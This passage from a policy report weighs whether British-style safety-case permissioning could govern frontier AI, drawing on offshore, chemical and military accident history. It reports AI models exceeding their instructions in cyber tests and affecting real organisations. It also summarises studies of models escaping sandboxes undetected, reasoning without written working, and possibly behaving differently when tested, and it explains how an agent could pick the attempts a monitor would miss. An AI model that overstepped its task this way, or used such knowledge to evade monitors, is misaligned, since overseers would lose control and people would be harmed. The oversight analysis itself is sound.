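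Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so Kaplan's first objection does not defeat the whole plan. The two companies' positions are fairly close. Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI research is done by AI. Neither company has given a figure at which development should stop.

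### The developer and its users

A rule based on the developer's size doesn't require measuring the model. OpenAI wants mandatory federal rules to be based on capability but to bind only what its policy chief calls a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). A developer's size is easy to find in its accounts, and the rule would also cover internal models.

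Revenue is a weaker test than spending on AI research. A new laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it has sold anything, while a supermarket with a harmless shopping assistant has revenue far above California's $500 million threshold. A company could, however, move some of its research spending to a subsidiary or partner to stay under a spending threshold, unless the law counted their spending together. Both tests would probably miss the distilled student model because it was cheap to make.

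A regulator could instead measure all of a company's computing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company log every job its chips run and separate work on new capabilities from serving customers and other uses. The log would include the experiments and synthetic data generation that a count of one training run's compute can miss. They concede that their basic method would not withstand companies determined to cheat, but argue that further auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how a company divides its compute, along with how much of its research is done by AI and how well people oversee its agents. These figures describe a company's activity, so a regulator could use them to choose which companies to inspect closely,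 but not to identify which of a company's models is dangerous.

The number of users measures exposure. The EU presumes that a model has a high impact on its market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and the Commission considers that impact as one factor when deciding whether to move a model to the upper level. Counting users makes sense for a fault that spreads through every product built on one model. But a developer could hold the number down by selling through resellers, and nobody can reliably count the users of a model that people download and copy.

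The number of users is a poor guide to the harms that most worry supporters of permissioning. A single terrorist could misuse a model, and an escaped agent could do harm without any users. In November 2026, Anthropic's strongest model was running inside the company and had no customers. It scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, against 179.4 for the best model Anthropic had released.

### Putting the measures in order

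A British law could use different measures for different decisions. A developer would notify the regulator before training if the planned compute exceeded a fairly low threshold, or if the company spent heavily enough on AI. Notification is a small burden, so it would matter little if the rule covered some harmless models. The developer would then track the model's loss and test it for dangerous abilities during training. A model that reached a capability threshold would enter the upper tier, where the developer would need permission.

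A model's tier would then depend on how the law treated an inconclusive test. In the trial with 200 novices, the model would stay in the lower tier if the law required proof of a dangerous ability, but would go into the upper tier if the developer had to rule out a large increase in the success rate. The second rule better fits the purpose of a permissioning regime, but it would send more harmless models to the assessors, especially if developers run out of tests hard enough for their models to fail.

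The distilled student needs separate treatment because it used too little compute to require notification and came from a company too small for the regulator to notice. The regulator could have the Commission's power to move a particular model up a tier, but it would first have to know that the model existed. It could learn of some such models from the teacher's developer, which can see when a customer is collecting answers on a large scale, but nobody can see this if the teacher's weights are public.

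## Can a developer show that the risk is low enough?

Once a model was in the upper tier, its developer would have to persuade a regulator that it had made the risk as low as reasonably practicable. An oil company does this with physics and decades of records of how valves and pipes fail, whereas an AI developer has test results, the safeguards around the model, and its experience of earlier models. Outside reviewers of this kind of evidence have generally agreed that the risk was low, but often for different reasons from the developer's.

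### What offshore engineers can measure

The gas platform in the earlier example had a serious leak about once in 100 years, and its shutdown valve failed about once in every 100 times it was needed. If one in ten of the leaks that got past the valve caught fire, the platform would have such a fire about once in 100,000 years.

The engineers could defend each of those numbers. Oil companies have pooled their records of equipment failures since the 1980s, and HSE has collected reports of offshore leaks since the 1990s. Engineers can also test their models of fire and explosion. In the 1990s, at Spadeadam in Cumbria, they exploded gas in a full-size mock-up of part of a platform and measured higher pressures than many models had predicted. They could then correct the models.

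Even so, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which HSE wrote for major-hazard inspectors, says that an estimate of how often an industrial accident will happen may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. In its 2001 principles, HSE considered uncertainty hardest to handle when nobody can test the competing models, which leaves only expert judgement. Frontier AI has a lot of this uncertainty, because no tested theory predicts how an AI model will behave once it can do something new.

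| Evidence | Offshore platform | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Ways it can fail | A list built up over decades | A partial list, which grew in the summer of 2026 |
| How often it fails | Records from many similar valves and pipes | Tests of one model, which may not apply to the next |
| Why it fails | Tested physics of pressure, fire and corrosion | No tested theory linking training to behaviour |
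| What a test shows | The valve's normal behaviour | Possibly only how the model behaves when it detects a test |

Multiplying the platform's numbers is reasonable because a leak doesn't normally make the valve seize. The same calculation could badly underestimate the risk from an AI agent. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of an agent's attempts to escape. One attempt in 100 would succeed if the agent tried at random moments, but almost all would succeed if it could tell which attempts the monitor would miss and made only those.

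### Showing that the model is too weak

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible safety arguments into four types. A developer can argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, or that the model can be trusted not to cause one. For models much more capable than people, the developer might have to rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have proved credible. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to this line of work in their safety frameworks.

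The argument from weakness, or inability, is the simplest. In 2024, Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for making this argument about cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways a model could help an attacker, chooses tasks that represent the difficult steps, and gives the model good tools to attempt them. If the model fails, the developer concludes that it could not help much with a real attack. That conclusion is wrong if the developer overlooked a type of attack, chose unrepresentative tasks, or didn't get the model's best performance.

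Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object that the template gives evidence but no argument for one of its claims, that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. A list of tests the model failed shows only that it failed those tests, so the template also needs an argument for why the model could not succeed some other way.

Their broader complaint is that AI safety cases concentrate on the finished model. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and not just because the test planes didn't crash. HSE takes a similar view of nuclear reactors. It said it would not license the type used at Chernobyl, because under some conditions losing liquid coolant would speed up the nuclear reaction. An AI developer could similarly leave dangerous biology out of the training data. An inability argument is stronger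 if the developer can show that the model was never taught the material as well as that it fails the tests, although a capable model might work out some of what was missing.

Inability arguments will probably no longer work for the most capable systems, according to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which cites the stealth that OpenAI's agents showed in the Hugging Face hack. The paper also points out that a case Google DeepMind described as an inability case relied on assumptions about oversight, so it was arguably a control case. The distinction matters to a company that buys the model, because the developer's overseers don't come with it.

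### Showing that safeguards would work

If the model could do serious harm, the developer has to show that something would prevent that harm. To prevent misuse, the developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and close the accounts of people who keep making such requests. It can then pay experts to attack these defences.

Suppose 500 independent attacks all fail. Statistically, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.6%. If 10,000 malicious people tried each year, as many as 60 might succeed. Real attackers also share tricks, so one success can quickly become many. The developer could reduce the number of successes by closing attackers' accounts quickly, but it would need separate evidence that this worked.

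Developers need a different defence against an agent that acts against their wishes. They typically use another AI model as a monitor, which reads the agent's actions and written reasoning and can block an action before it does harm. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

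In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe ways oversight could get worse. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

One of these properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning, since a monitor can't read reasoning that the model never writes down. AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. No earlier model AISI tested had solved problems that would take such a student more than about six minutes. Recent models were also better at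 leaving specified things out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. A newer model, which AISI identified only by a code name, escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts.

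These figures do not estimate how often a released model would escape, because the researchers asked the model to escape and tested a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards off. The monitor also caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. A developer could use that in a safety case, because a stronger sandbox forces an agent to take more complicated steps, which are easier for the monitor to catch. But the developer would have to test both the sandbox and the monitor again for each new model. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

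### Showing that the model can be trusted

A developer could avoid depending on monitors if it could show that its model would not try to do harm. The difficulty, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), is that "Alignment is not solved". *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* says its authors would welcome a case that a model was safe in any setting because it was aligned, but that they knew of none.

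AISI had seen the problem in its own tests. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The safeguards were off, and AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as it usually did at the time. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). All the runs used one kind of test, so 21% should not be taken as the rate for ordinary use, but the result is enough to refute a claim that the model never exceeds its instructions.

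Anthropic also had to find out how often its models had done this before. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 records of tests and found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed a set of records that contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious.

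A developer has better evidence than an offshore operator in this respect, because an oil company could not review every shift on every platform. Under HSE's principles, a lack of evidence of risk is not proof of safety, but it may be meaningful if people have looked thoroughly and for a long time. The larger search seems to meet that standard better than the first. Its weakness is that a Claude model checked the records of other Claude models and might share their blind spots.

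### One published case, taken apart

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is the most detailed public attempt to put all this together. One part uses eight claims to argue that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment.

| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
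| 3 | Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from severe hidden misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Low |
| 5 | Catastrophic harm from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | Likely to be mitigated |
| 6 | Catastrophic harm from the misalignment in claim 3 | Somewhat likely to be mitigated |
| 7 | Anthropic's list of ways things could go wrong | Sufficient |
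| 8 | Risk from misalignment that somebody engineered deliberately | Low |

In claim 6, Anthropic judged its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have severe, pervasive and hidden misalignment. The case therefore depends heavily on claim 1, that the model could not do much covertly, and claim 3, that it does not have this kind of misalignment.

Anthropic supports claim 3 with four lines of evidence. It judges hidden misalignment unlikely from its experience with earlier models, and separately from its examination of these models. It judges hidden misalignment somewhat unlikely from its experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, and separately from its knowledge of how it trained these models. None of the four supports "very unlikely" on its own, so Anthropic has to combine them.

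The examination of the models is probably the weakest step, because a misaligned model might recognise the examination and behave well. Suppose the other evidence leaves a 5% chance of severe hidden misalignment. If the examination would catch 90% of such models, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.5%. If it would catch only 20%, because the models usually recognise it, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 4%. Anthropic lists the possibility that models detect tests more often than it believes as a limitation of the report.

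### Putting a number on confidence

A regulator might want to know how confident the developer is in its whole argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) considers expressing that confidence as a probability that the argument supports the main claim. The probability depends on confidence in every piece of evidence and reasoning. If a case needs eight independent claims to be true, and the developer is 95% sure of each, it can be only 66% sure that all eight are true.

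The paper compares the task to working out the 95% in a weather forecast. But a forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts can check whether it rained on about 95% of the days given a 95% chance. AI safety cases can't be checked this way, because there will never be hundreds of AI catastrophes to compare them with.

Extremely low targets are hard to defend because the argument that a developer has met them may be wrong. Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case with a target of less than a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. Suppose a developer calculates that it meets this target, but there is a 1% chance that its whole argument is wrong and the true risk is one in 1,000 per year. That possibility alone adds a yearly risk of one in 100,000, a hundred times the target. A more precise calculation would not reduce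 this risk. The developer would have to reduce the chance that its argument was wrong, or add a safeguard that worked even if it was.

### What METR made of the evidence

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. The first, which Anthropic published as an exercise in October 2025, was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It judged the risk that misaligned actions by the company's released models would contribute to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible".

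In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, which METR considered too small and too coarse to show much about the risk. The report had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests, which indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields.

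The August report got a similar response. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) concluded that the risk in July was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or Anthropic's alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

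This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but did neither. Its conclusion was also only a best guess, which falls far short of demonstrating safety. More importantly, if the models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, each improvement removes some of that safety, and the safeguards have to become good enough before those limits are gone.

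METR had much more access when it examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low in July, but it thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

Readers can't check that judgement properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A regulator with legal powers could read the confidential version, as HSE's assessors can read a full offshore safety case. But much of the evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and fuller access would not have settled which was right.

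Anthropic's arguments look weak partly because it has published so many of them. Other companies have also begun to allow outside scrutiny. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### The ALARP calculation

Under the ALARP test, a developer must also show that any further precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose an AI model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people, and an extra safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent an average of 0.05 deaths a year.

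The calculation needs a value for preventing a death. HSE's instructions to its major-hazard inspectors still use about £1 million. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives a newer figure for a fatal injury at work, £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Rounded to £2 million, the newer figure makes the safeguard worth £100,000 a year.

HSE's rules of thumb for gross disproportion go back to the Sizewell B inquiry, where it suggested that costs of up to three times the benefit were proportionate for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it suggested twice the benefit for low risks and ten times for high ones. Major-hazard inspectors use a factor of at least ten where a risk is on the boundary of being unacceptable. With a factor of ten, the developer would have to pay up to £1 million a year for the safeguard.

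If the true chance of the accident is a hundred times higher, every later figure rises a hundredfold:

| | Chance of 1 in 10,000 a year | Chance of 1 in 100 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths without the safeguard | 0.1 a year | 10 a year |
| Deaths the safeguard prevents | 0.05 a year | 5 a year |
| Value at £2 million a death | £100,000 | £10 million |
| Most the developer must spend, at a factor of ten | £1 million | £100 million |

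Suppose the safeguard costs £20 million a year. On the lower estimate, that is 200 times the benefit, so the developer need not buy it. On the higher estimate it is only twice the benefit, and HSE says a precaution at that ratio must go in. (A 1 in 100 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths would also be far beyond the limit that HSE derived from Canvey Island, so the model might not be allowed to run at all.)

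A developer can't solve this problem by using only the estimate it thinks more likely. If it gives the lower figure a 90% chance of being right and the higher one 10%, the average is about 1 in 900. The safeguard is then worth about £1.1 million a year, and more than 90% of that value comes from the higher, less likely estimate.

The number of deaths matters just as much. The Edwards test counts time as well as money, so a developer might have to consider delaying a release for three months to improve its safeguards. If the delay cost £2.5 billion and halved a 1 in 100 chance of 1,000 deaths over the model's one year of use, the cost would be 250 times the benefit. If the accident could kill 100,000 people, the cost would be 2.5 times the benefit, and ALARP would probably require the delay.

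HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument in an ALARP decision, and it advises companies to vary their assumptions to see whether the answer changes. In this case, the answer changes completely. HSE normally starts from established good practice, but AISI says many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood, so there is little good practice to use.

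HSE inspectors also apply the precautionary principle if there is good reason to think that serious harm might occur, even if it is unlikely, and the evidence is too uncertain to reject a precaution because of its cost. The company should then take measures that look reasonable on their face. Its assessors can choose these measures using credible scenarios, which range from the most likely worst case to the worst case possible. In June 2025, HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidance for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles behind its limits on tolerable risk.

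The incidents of 2026 are good reason to think serious harm might occur, and the table shows that a developer couldn't reject the £20 million safeguard because of its cost, so the developer would have to buy it. The precautionary principle helps less with the three-month delay, because people will disagree about whether a delay costing billions is reasonable on its face.

### A weak case as grounds for refusal

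Opponents of permissioning could conclude from this that safety cases don't work for frontier AI. Supporters can reply that under a rule like the offshore one, a weak case is itself grounds for refusal. If a developer can't say whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, the regulator has a reason to withhold permission.

METR's reviews make that reply harder to apply than it sounds, because a regulator in METR's position would have to refuse models it thought were probably low-risk.

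## Did permissioning make major accidents rarer?

Clear evidence that permissioning had prevented disasters elsewhere would make it easier for a regulator to defend refusing a model that was probably safe. Since the safety case rules took effect in 1993, no accident on a British offshore platform has killed nearly as many people as Piper Alpha. But the British North Sea had only one such disaster in its first twenty years or so of production. Even if the rate had stayed at one in twenty years, there would have been about a 19% chance of no such disaster in the next 33 years. The best evidence therefore comes from more frequent events, such as leaks and failed inspections.

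### HSE's evaluation in 1995

HSE first tried to measure the effect in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). The evaluation combined two studies of HSE's own assessment records with three Aberdeen University surveys, which covered managers, workers and costs.

The most quoted result came from thirteen safety cases that gave the risk of death before and after planned improvements. The operators' figures implied that, of the roughly 2,250 people working on the thirteen installations, an average of 4 would die each year before the improvements and 1.19 afterwards, a fall of about 70%. The average worker's annual risk would fall from about 1 in 560, which is above HSE's limit for tolerable risk, to about 1 in 1,900. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction.

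These were calculations by companies that needed HSE to accept their safety cases. HSE had not checked whether the thirteen installations were typical. It warned that the regulations probably did not cause the whole reduction, because companies were also modifying old platforms for commercial reasons.

The survey of managers had the same problem. Nine of the 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, but ten of the other twelve gave more credit to Lord Cullen's report. The researchers estimated that the industry spent or committed £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion on safety between Piper Alpha and the end of 1995, and attributed just over half of it to the safety case regulations. Much of the rest would presumably have made platforms safer even without the regulations.

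HSE's records give some idea of what the assessors themselves added. By March 1995 the assessors had sent operators 588 notes raising serious issues. In a limited sample of notes, about 10% led to tangible safety improvements and the rest only to clarification or more information. Some improvements were substantial. One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform, and another withdrew its drilling rig from the British market after failing to show that the risks were tolerable. HSE thought the prospect of a searching assessment might have achieved as much as the assessments did, which is plausible but very hard to measure.

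By the end of November 1995, HSE had accepted all 225 safety cases for existing installations, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. It refused none, but accepted many only after operators committed to major improvements.

### Thirty years of leaks

Leaks of oil and gas, which the industry calls hydrocarbon releases, are the best available warning sign of a fire or explosion. They happen often enough to be counted, and the Piper Alpha disaster began with one. But HSE's detailed records start in 1992, so nobody can use them to compare the years before and after Piper Alpha.

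In *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp analysed leaks from 1995 to 2011, allowing for each installation's type, age, location and water depth. They found that leaks fell by 3.2% a year, or about 40% over the period. They credited both the companies and the regulator.

The study's results give reasons for caution. The trend was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included the price of oil. Separate estimates for each year show that leaks hardly changed until 2004, then fell to about 40% below the 1995 level by 2008. (The estimate for 2011 was almost five times the 1995 level, which looks like a fault in the data.) If the 1992 regulations caused the fall, they took more than ten years to do so. The large HSE inspection programme that began in 2004 would fit the timing better, as would rising oil prices, which gave companies more money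 for repairs.

The study also had no control group of similar platforms without safety cases, because the regulations covered every British installation. HSE's *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification* tried to get round this by comparing independent verification with a hypothetical continuation of the old system of certificates. Its findings therefore depend on assumptions about what would have happened under that system.

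Official figures for the ten years to 2021 look better or worse depending on what one counts. The table adds up the yearly numbers from HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022).

| | 2012–2016 | 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Major releases | 22 | 11 |
| Significant releases | 172 | 119 |
| Minor releases | 262 | 226 |
| Deaths | 4 | 0 |
| Average yearly releases per million barrels produced a day | 67 | 65 |

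The number of major releases halved, but the release rate per unit of oil and gas produced barely changed, partly because companies had to report more kinds of leak. Of the 91 releases in 2021, 28 were reportable only under newer European rules. Without them, that year's rate would fall from 67 to about 46. Production is also an imperfect measure of exposure, because an old platform still has all its pipes as its output falls.

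Deaths are even less informative about major accidents. None of the four people who died was killed in a fire or explosion. Two fell from a height or were maintaining a lifeboat, one was trapped when something collapsed, and one drowned or suffocated. The figures also exclude helicopter flights to and from platforms, one of which crashed in April 2009, killing 16 people.

Serious leaks still happen. There were two major releases in 2022 (OEUK, 2024). HSE's provisional figures show none in 2025 and one in the first quarter of 2026, when 500 kg of hydraulic oil escaped on Piper B, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha (OEUK, *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2026*, 2026). Classifying releases by severity also involves judgement. In May 2025, HSE told an industry meeting that there had probably been no major releases in 2024, but that it had downgraded some significant gas releases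 because of where they happened or how likely they were to escalate (HSE, 2025).

### Accepted safety cases and rusting platforms

The inspection programme that began in 2004, Key Programme 3, examined whether operators were maintaining the equipment their safety cases relied on. Over three years, HSE inspectors visited nearly 100 installations run by 33 companies. They rated each part of the maintenance system green, amber or red. Amber meant an isolated failure or an incomplete system, and red meant a major failing or a breach of the law, according to HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3*.

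Offshore Technology reported that 58% of the installations were rated amber or red for the physical condition of their plant. All of the installations needed an accepted safety case to operate. Powell (2008), the head of HSE's Offshore Division, said in *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity* that the main pipes and vessels were in reasonable condition but that valves and other secondary equipment were still deteriorating. On mobile drilling rigs, inspectors worried about the doors and ventilation of the crew's refuge and the water sprays for fighting fires, all of which had been important on Piper Alpha.

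Powell traced the decline to the 1990s, when low oil prices led companies to cut staff and maintenance. Senior managers mostly watched figures on everyday injuries, which are a poor measure of the risk of an explosion. Those figures were improving, with major injuries offshore falling from 75 in 1998/99 to 45 in 2007/08. A board could easily have believed that its platforms were getting safer when their valves were seizing up.

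The industry's trade association denied that the installations were unsafe, arguing that HSE would have had a duty to shut them down if they had been. That is reasonable as far as immediate danger goes, but a platform can run for years with a broken fire pump if there is no fire. By July 2009, companies had dealt with all the red lights, according to SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009). The programme is evidence that safety cases alone did not keep equipment in good order, and that a regulator could get companies to repair it.

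Offshore Engineer (2016) reported that maintenance backlogs were growing even after the repairs, though partly because companies were looking harder and listing more work. HSE's inspectors rated 26% of the topics they examined as poor or worse in 2021 and, according to the training company Astutis, 30% in 2024. Inspectors visit weaker operators more often, so these percentages probably make the whole industry look worse than it is. But they show no steady improvement, and HSE had warned in 2018 that performance was stagnating (HSE's *Process safety leadership findings of Energy Division inspection programme* (2025)).

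### Buncefield

The statistics for chemical sites are no better. A fire, explosion or leak counts as an officially reportable major accident if it involves at least 5% of a substance's upper-tier threshold, kills somebody, or does enough damage, among other criteria. Such accidents are rare. Suppose Britain has five a year on average, and better regulation cuts that to four. Chance alone would typically move the count up or down by about two each year, so it would take decades to detect the improvement. Changes to the thresholds in 1999, 2005 and 2015 also altered which sites were in the count.

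The most damaging accident under COMAH happened at an upper-tier site, the Buncefield oil depot near Hemel Hempstead. Early on Sunday 11 December 2005, a pipeline was filling a tank with petrol. At about 3 a.m. the gauge stuck, so staff in the control room saw a steady level while the tank kept filling. A separate switch should have cut off the flow when the petrol got too high, but it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. Nobody on the site knew this, so there was no padlock and the switch did not work. More than 250,000 litres of petrol overflowed, and at 6.01 a.m. the vapour exploded. The blast killed nobody, but it injured 43 people and wrecked the neighbouring business park, which would have been full of people on a weekday.

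At Buncefield, the gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week, and the switch could not have worked at all, although on paper two independent protections should hardly ever fail together. Until then, the site had avoided an overflow mostly because staff noticed in time.

Before the accident, experts had expected an overflowing petrol tank to cause a fire, but not such a violent explosion, so safety reports across the industry did not include plans for one. A regulator who examined such a report closely would probably have made the same mistake. A proper test would have found the broken switch, though. The offshore rules would have required an independent verifier to carry out such a test, but COMAH did not.

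If the vapour had drifted away that night without igniting, the official count would have missed the escape, because the quantity alone would not have made it a reportable major accident. Roughly 190 tonnes of petrol escaped, well below the reporting level of 1,250 tonnes, which is 5% of the present upper-tier threshold for petrol.

### Montara

Australia also requires safety cases offshore. On 21 August 2009, a well at the Montara field in the Timor Sea blew out, and oil and gas leaked for more than ten weeks. All 69 workers escaped. The government's commission of inquiry found that the cement at the bottom of the well was defective. It also found that the operator, PTTEP Australasia, had not tested the cement properly and had installed only one of two planned pressure caps higher up.

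A safety case covered the drilling rig, but a different regulator, in Australia's Northern Territory, approved the plans for the well. The commission criticised that regulator for doing too little to check them. The safety case system can't fairly be blamed for a well it didn't cover, but it does little to protect a platform's workers if another regulator handles the greatest hazard. Australia later made its specialist offshore safety regulator, now called NOPSEMA, responsible for well integrity. NOPSEMA (2026) reported no deaths in 2025 and injury rates near a five-year low, though, as in Britain, these figures mostly concern everyday accidents.

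### The Nimrod safety case

The strongest evidence against safety cases comes from military aviation. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct, a danger that had been in the design for decades.

The defence company BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the Nimrod in 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that it was a "lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", including the one that probably destroyed the aircraft. The Ministry of Defence and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, had both failed to challenge the work properly. Haddon-Cave thought the underlying problem was that everyone assumed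 the aircraft was "safe anyway" after some thirty years of flying, and so treated the safety case as a way to document that belief.

The Nimrod's thirty years of flying were weak evidence that it was safe, as a clean record would have been at Flixborough. But the Nimrod case is harder to count against permissioning. The ministry owned the aircraft, commissioned the safety case and approved it, so no outside regulator could ground the fleet if the argument was poor. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and having people who knew the aircraft write them. He also wanted a military aviation regulator independent of those who ran the fleets.

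### The argument after Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010, a blowout at the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 people. The American regulator relied mainly on prescriptive rules. In 2011 the president's commission of inquiry recommended supplementing them with an approach "similar to the 'safety case' approach in the North Sea". *Explaining “Safety Case”*, by the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins, describes this recommendation.

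The commission reported that from 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high for offshore workers in American waters as for those in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. This comparison is the best-known evidence that North Sea regulation works, but it covers all deaths at work, most of which don't come from major accidents.

Conditions such as water depth also differ. In Acheampong and colleagues' study, British installations in more than 100 metres of water had at least 70% more leaks than those in shallower water, under the same law. The paper also cites American research linking accidents to deep water. "European waters" also include Norway's, where companies need official consent at several stages but the regulator does not accept a safety case for each platform. If Norway is about as safe as Britain, accepting safety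 cases cannot be the main reason. Norwegian studies summarised by Acheampong and colleagues point to more ordinary causes, such as poor leadership and night-shift maintenance.

Hopkins, who supports safety cases, cites an expert who tried counting major accidents and found the numbers far too small to rely on. The count also depended on how the expert defined a major accident, which left out a Norwegian platform that sank in 1991 while being towed out of a fjord with nobody on board. The lack of reliable numbers is awkward for supporters of safety cases in the United States, where the government expects a new rule to pass a cost-benefit test.

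**Secrecy and staff.** In *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011), the American law professor Rena Steinzor opposed the commission's recommendation. Steinzor objected that only the company, the regulator and sometimes workers' representatives could read a full safety case, and that British law tolerated higher risks than American law should. Steinzor added that the American regulator had only 55 to 60 inspectors for 3,500 facilities in the Gulf, and cited the neglect that Key Programme 3 had found. *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self Regulation*, a blog post from the Center for Progressive Reform, a group Steinzor led, concluded that safety cases amounted to leaving each facility to its managers' discretion.

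Secrecy is a weakness of safety cases, even for the people they are meant to protect. When Aberdeen University surveyed 1,102 offshore workers for HSE's 1995 evaluation, almost a quarter thought safety cases were instructions from HSE. Nearly a fifth of safety representatives did not know that managers had to consult them. But a government could require companies to publish most of a safety case without shifting the burden of proof, just as COMAH already requires basic facts about chemical sites to be published.

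Hopkins and Steinzor disagree less about staffing than they first appear to. Hopkins treats a competent regulator, able to challenge the company's argument, as part of what makes a safety case regime work. Steinzor thought the United States would never pay for one. The country chose a middle course, which Weaver (2014), in *The Role of the Regulator*, describes as mimicking many principles of the safety case. Companies must run a safety management system but don't need a regulator to accept a safety case before they start.

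**Confirmation bias.** Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised a more fundamental objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will notice supporting evidence and overlook the rest, so they should look for ways the system could be dangerous instead. In testimony published in the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, she used the Nimrod as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which staff write elaborate arguments and do little to make them true.

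Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". Peter Wilkinson called this a bold statement and disputed it in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a review of Leveson's paper. Wilkinson's position is stronger, because governments tend to require safety cases where the work is already dangerous. A high accident rate in those industries is therefore weak evidence of whether the safety cases help.

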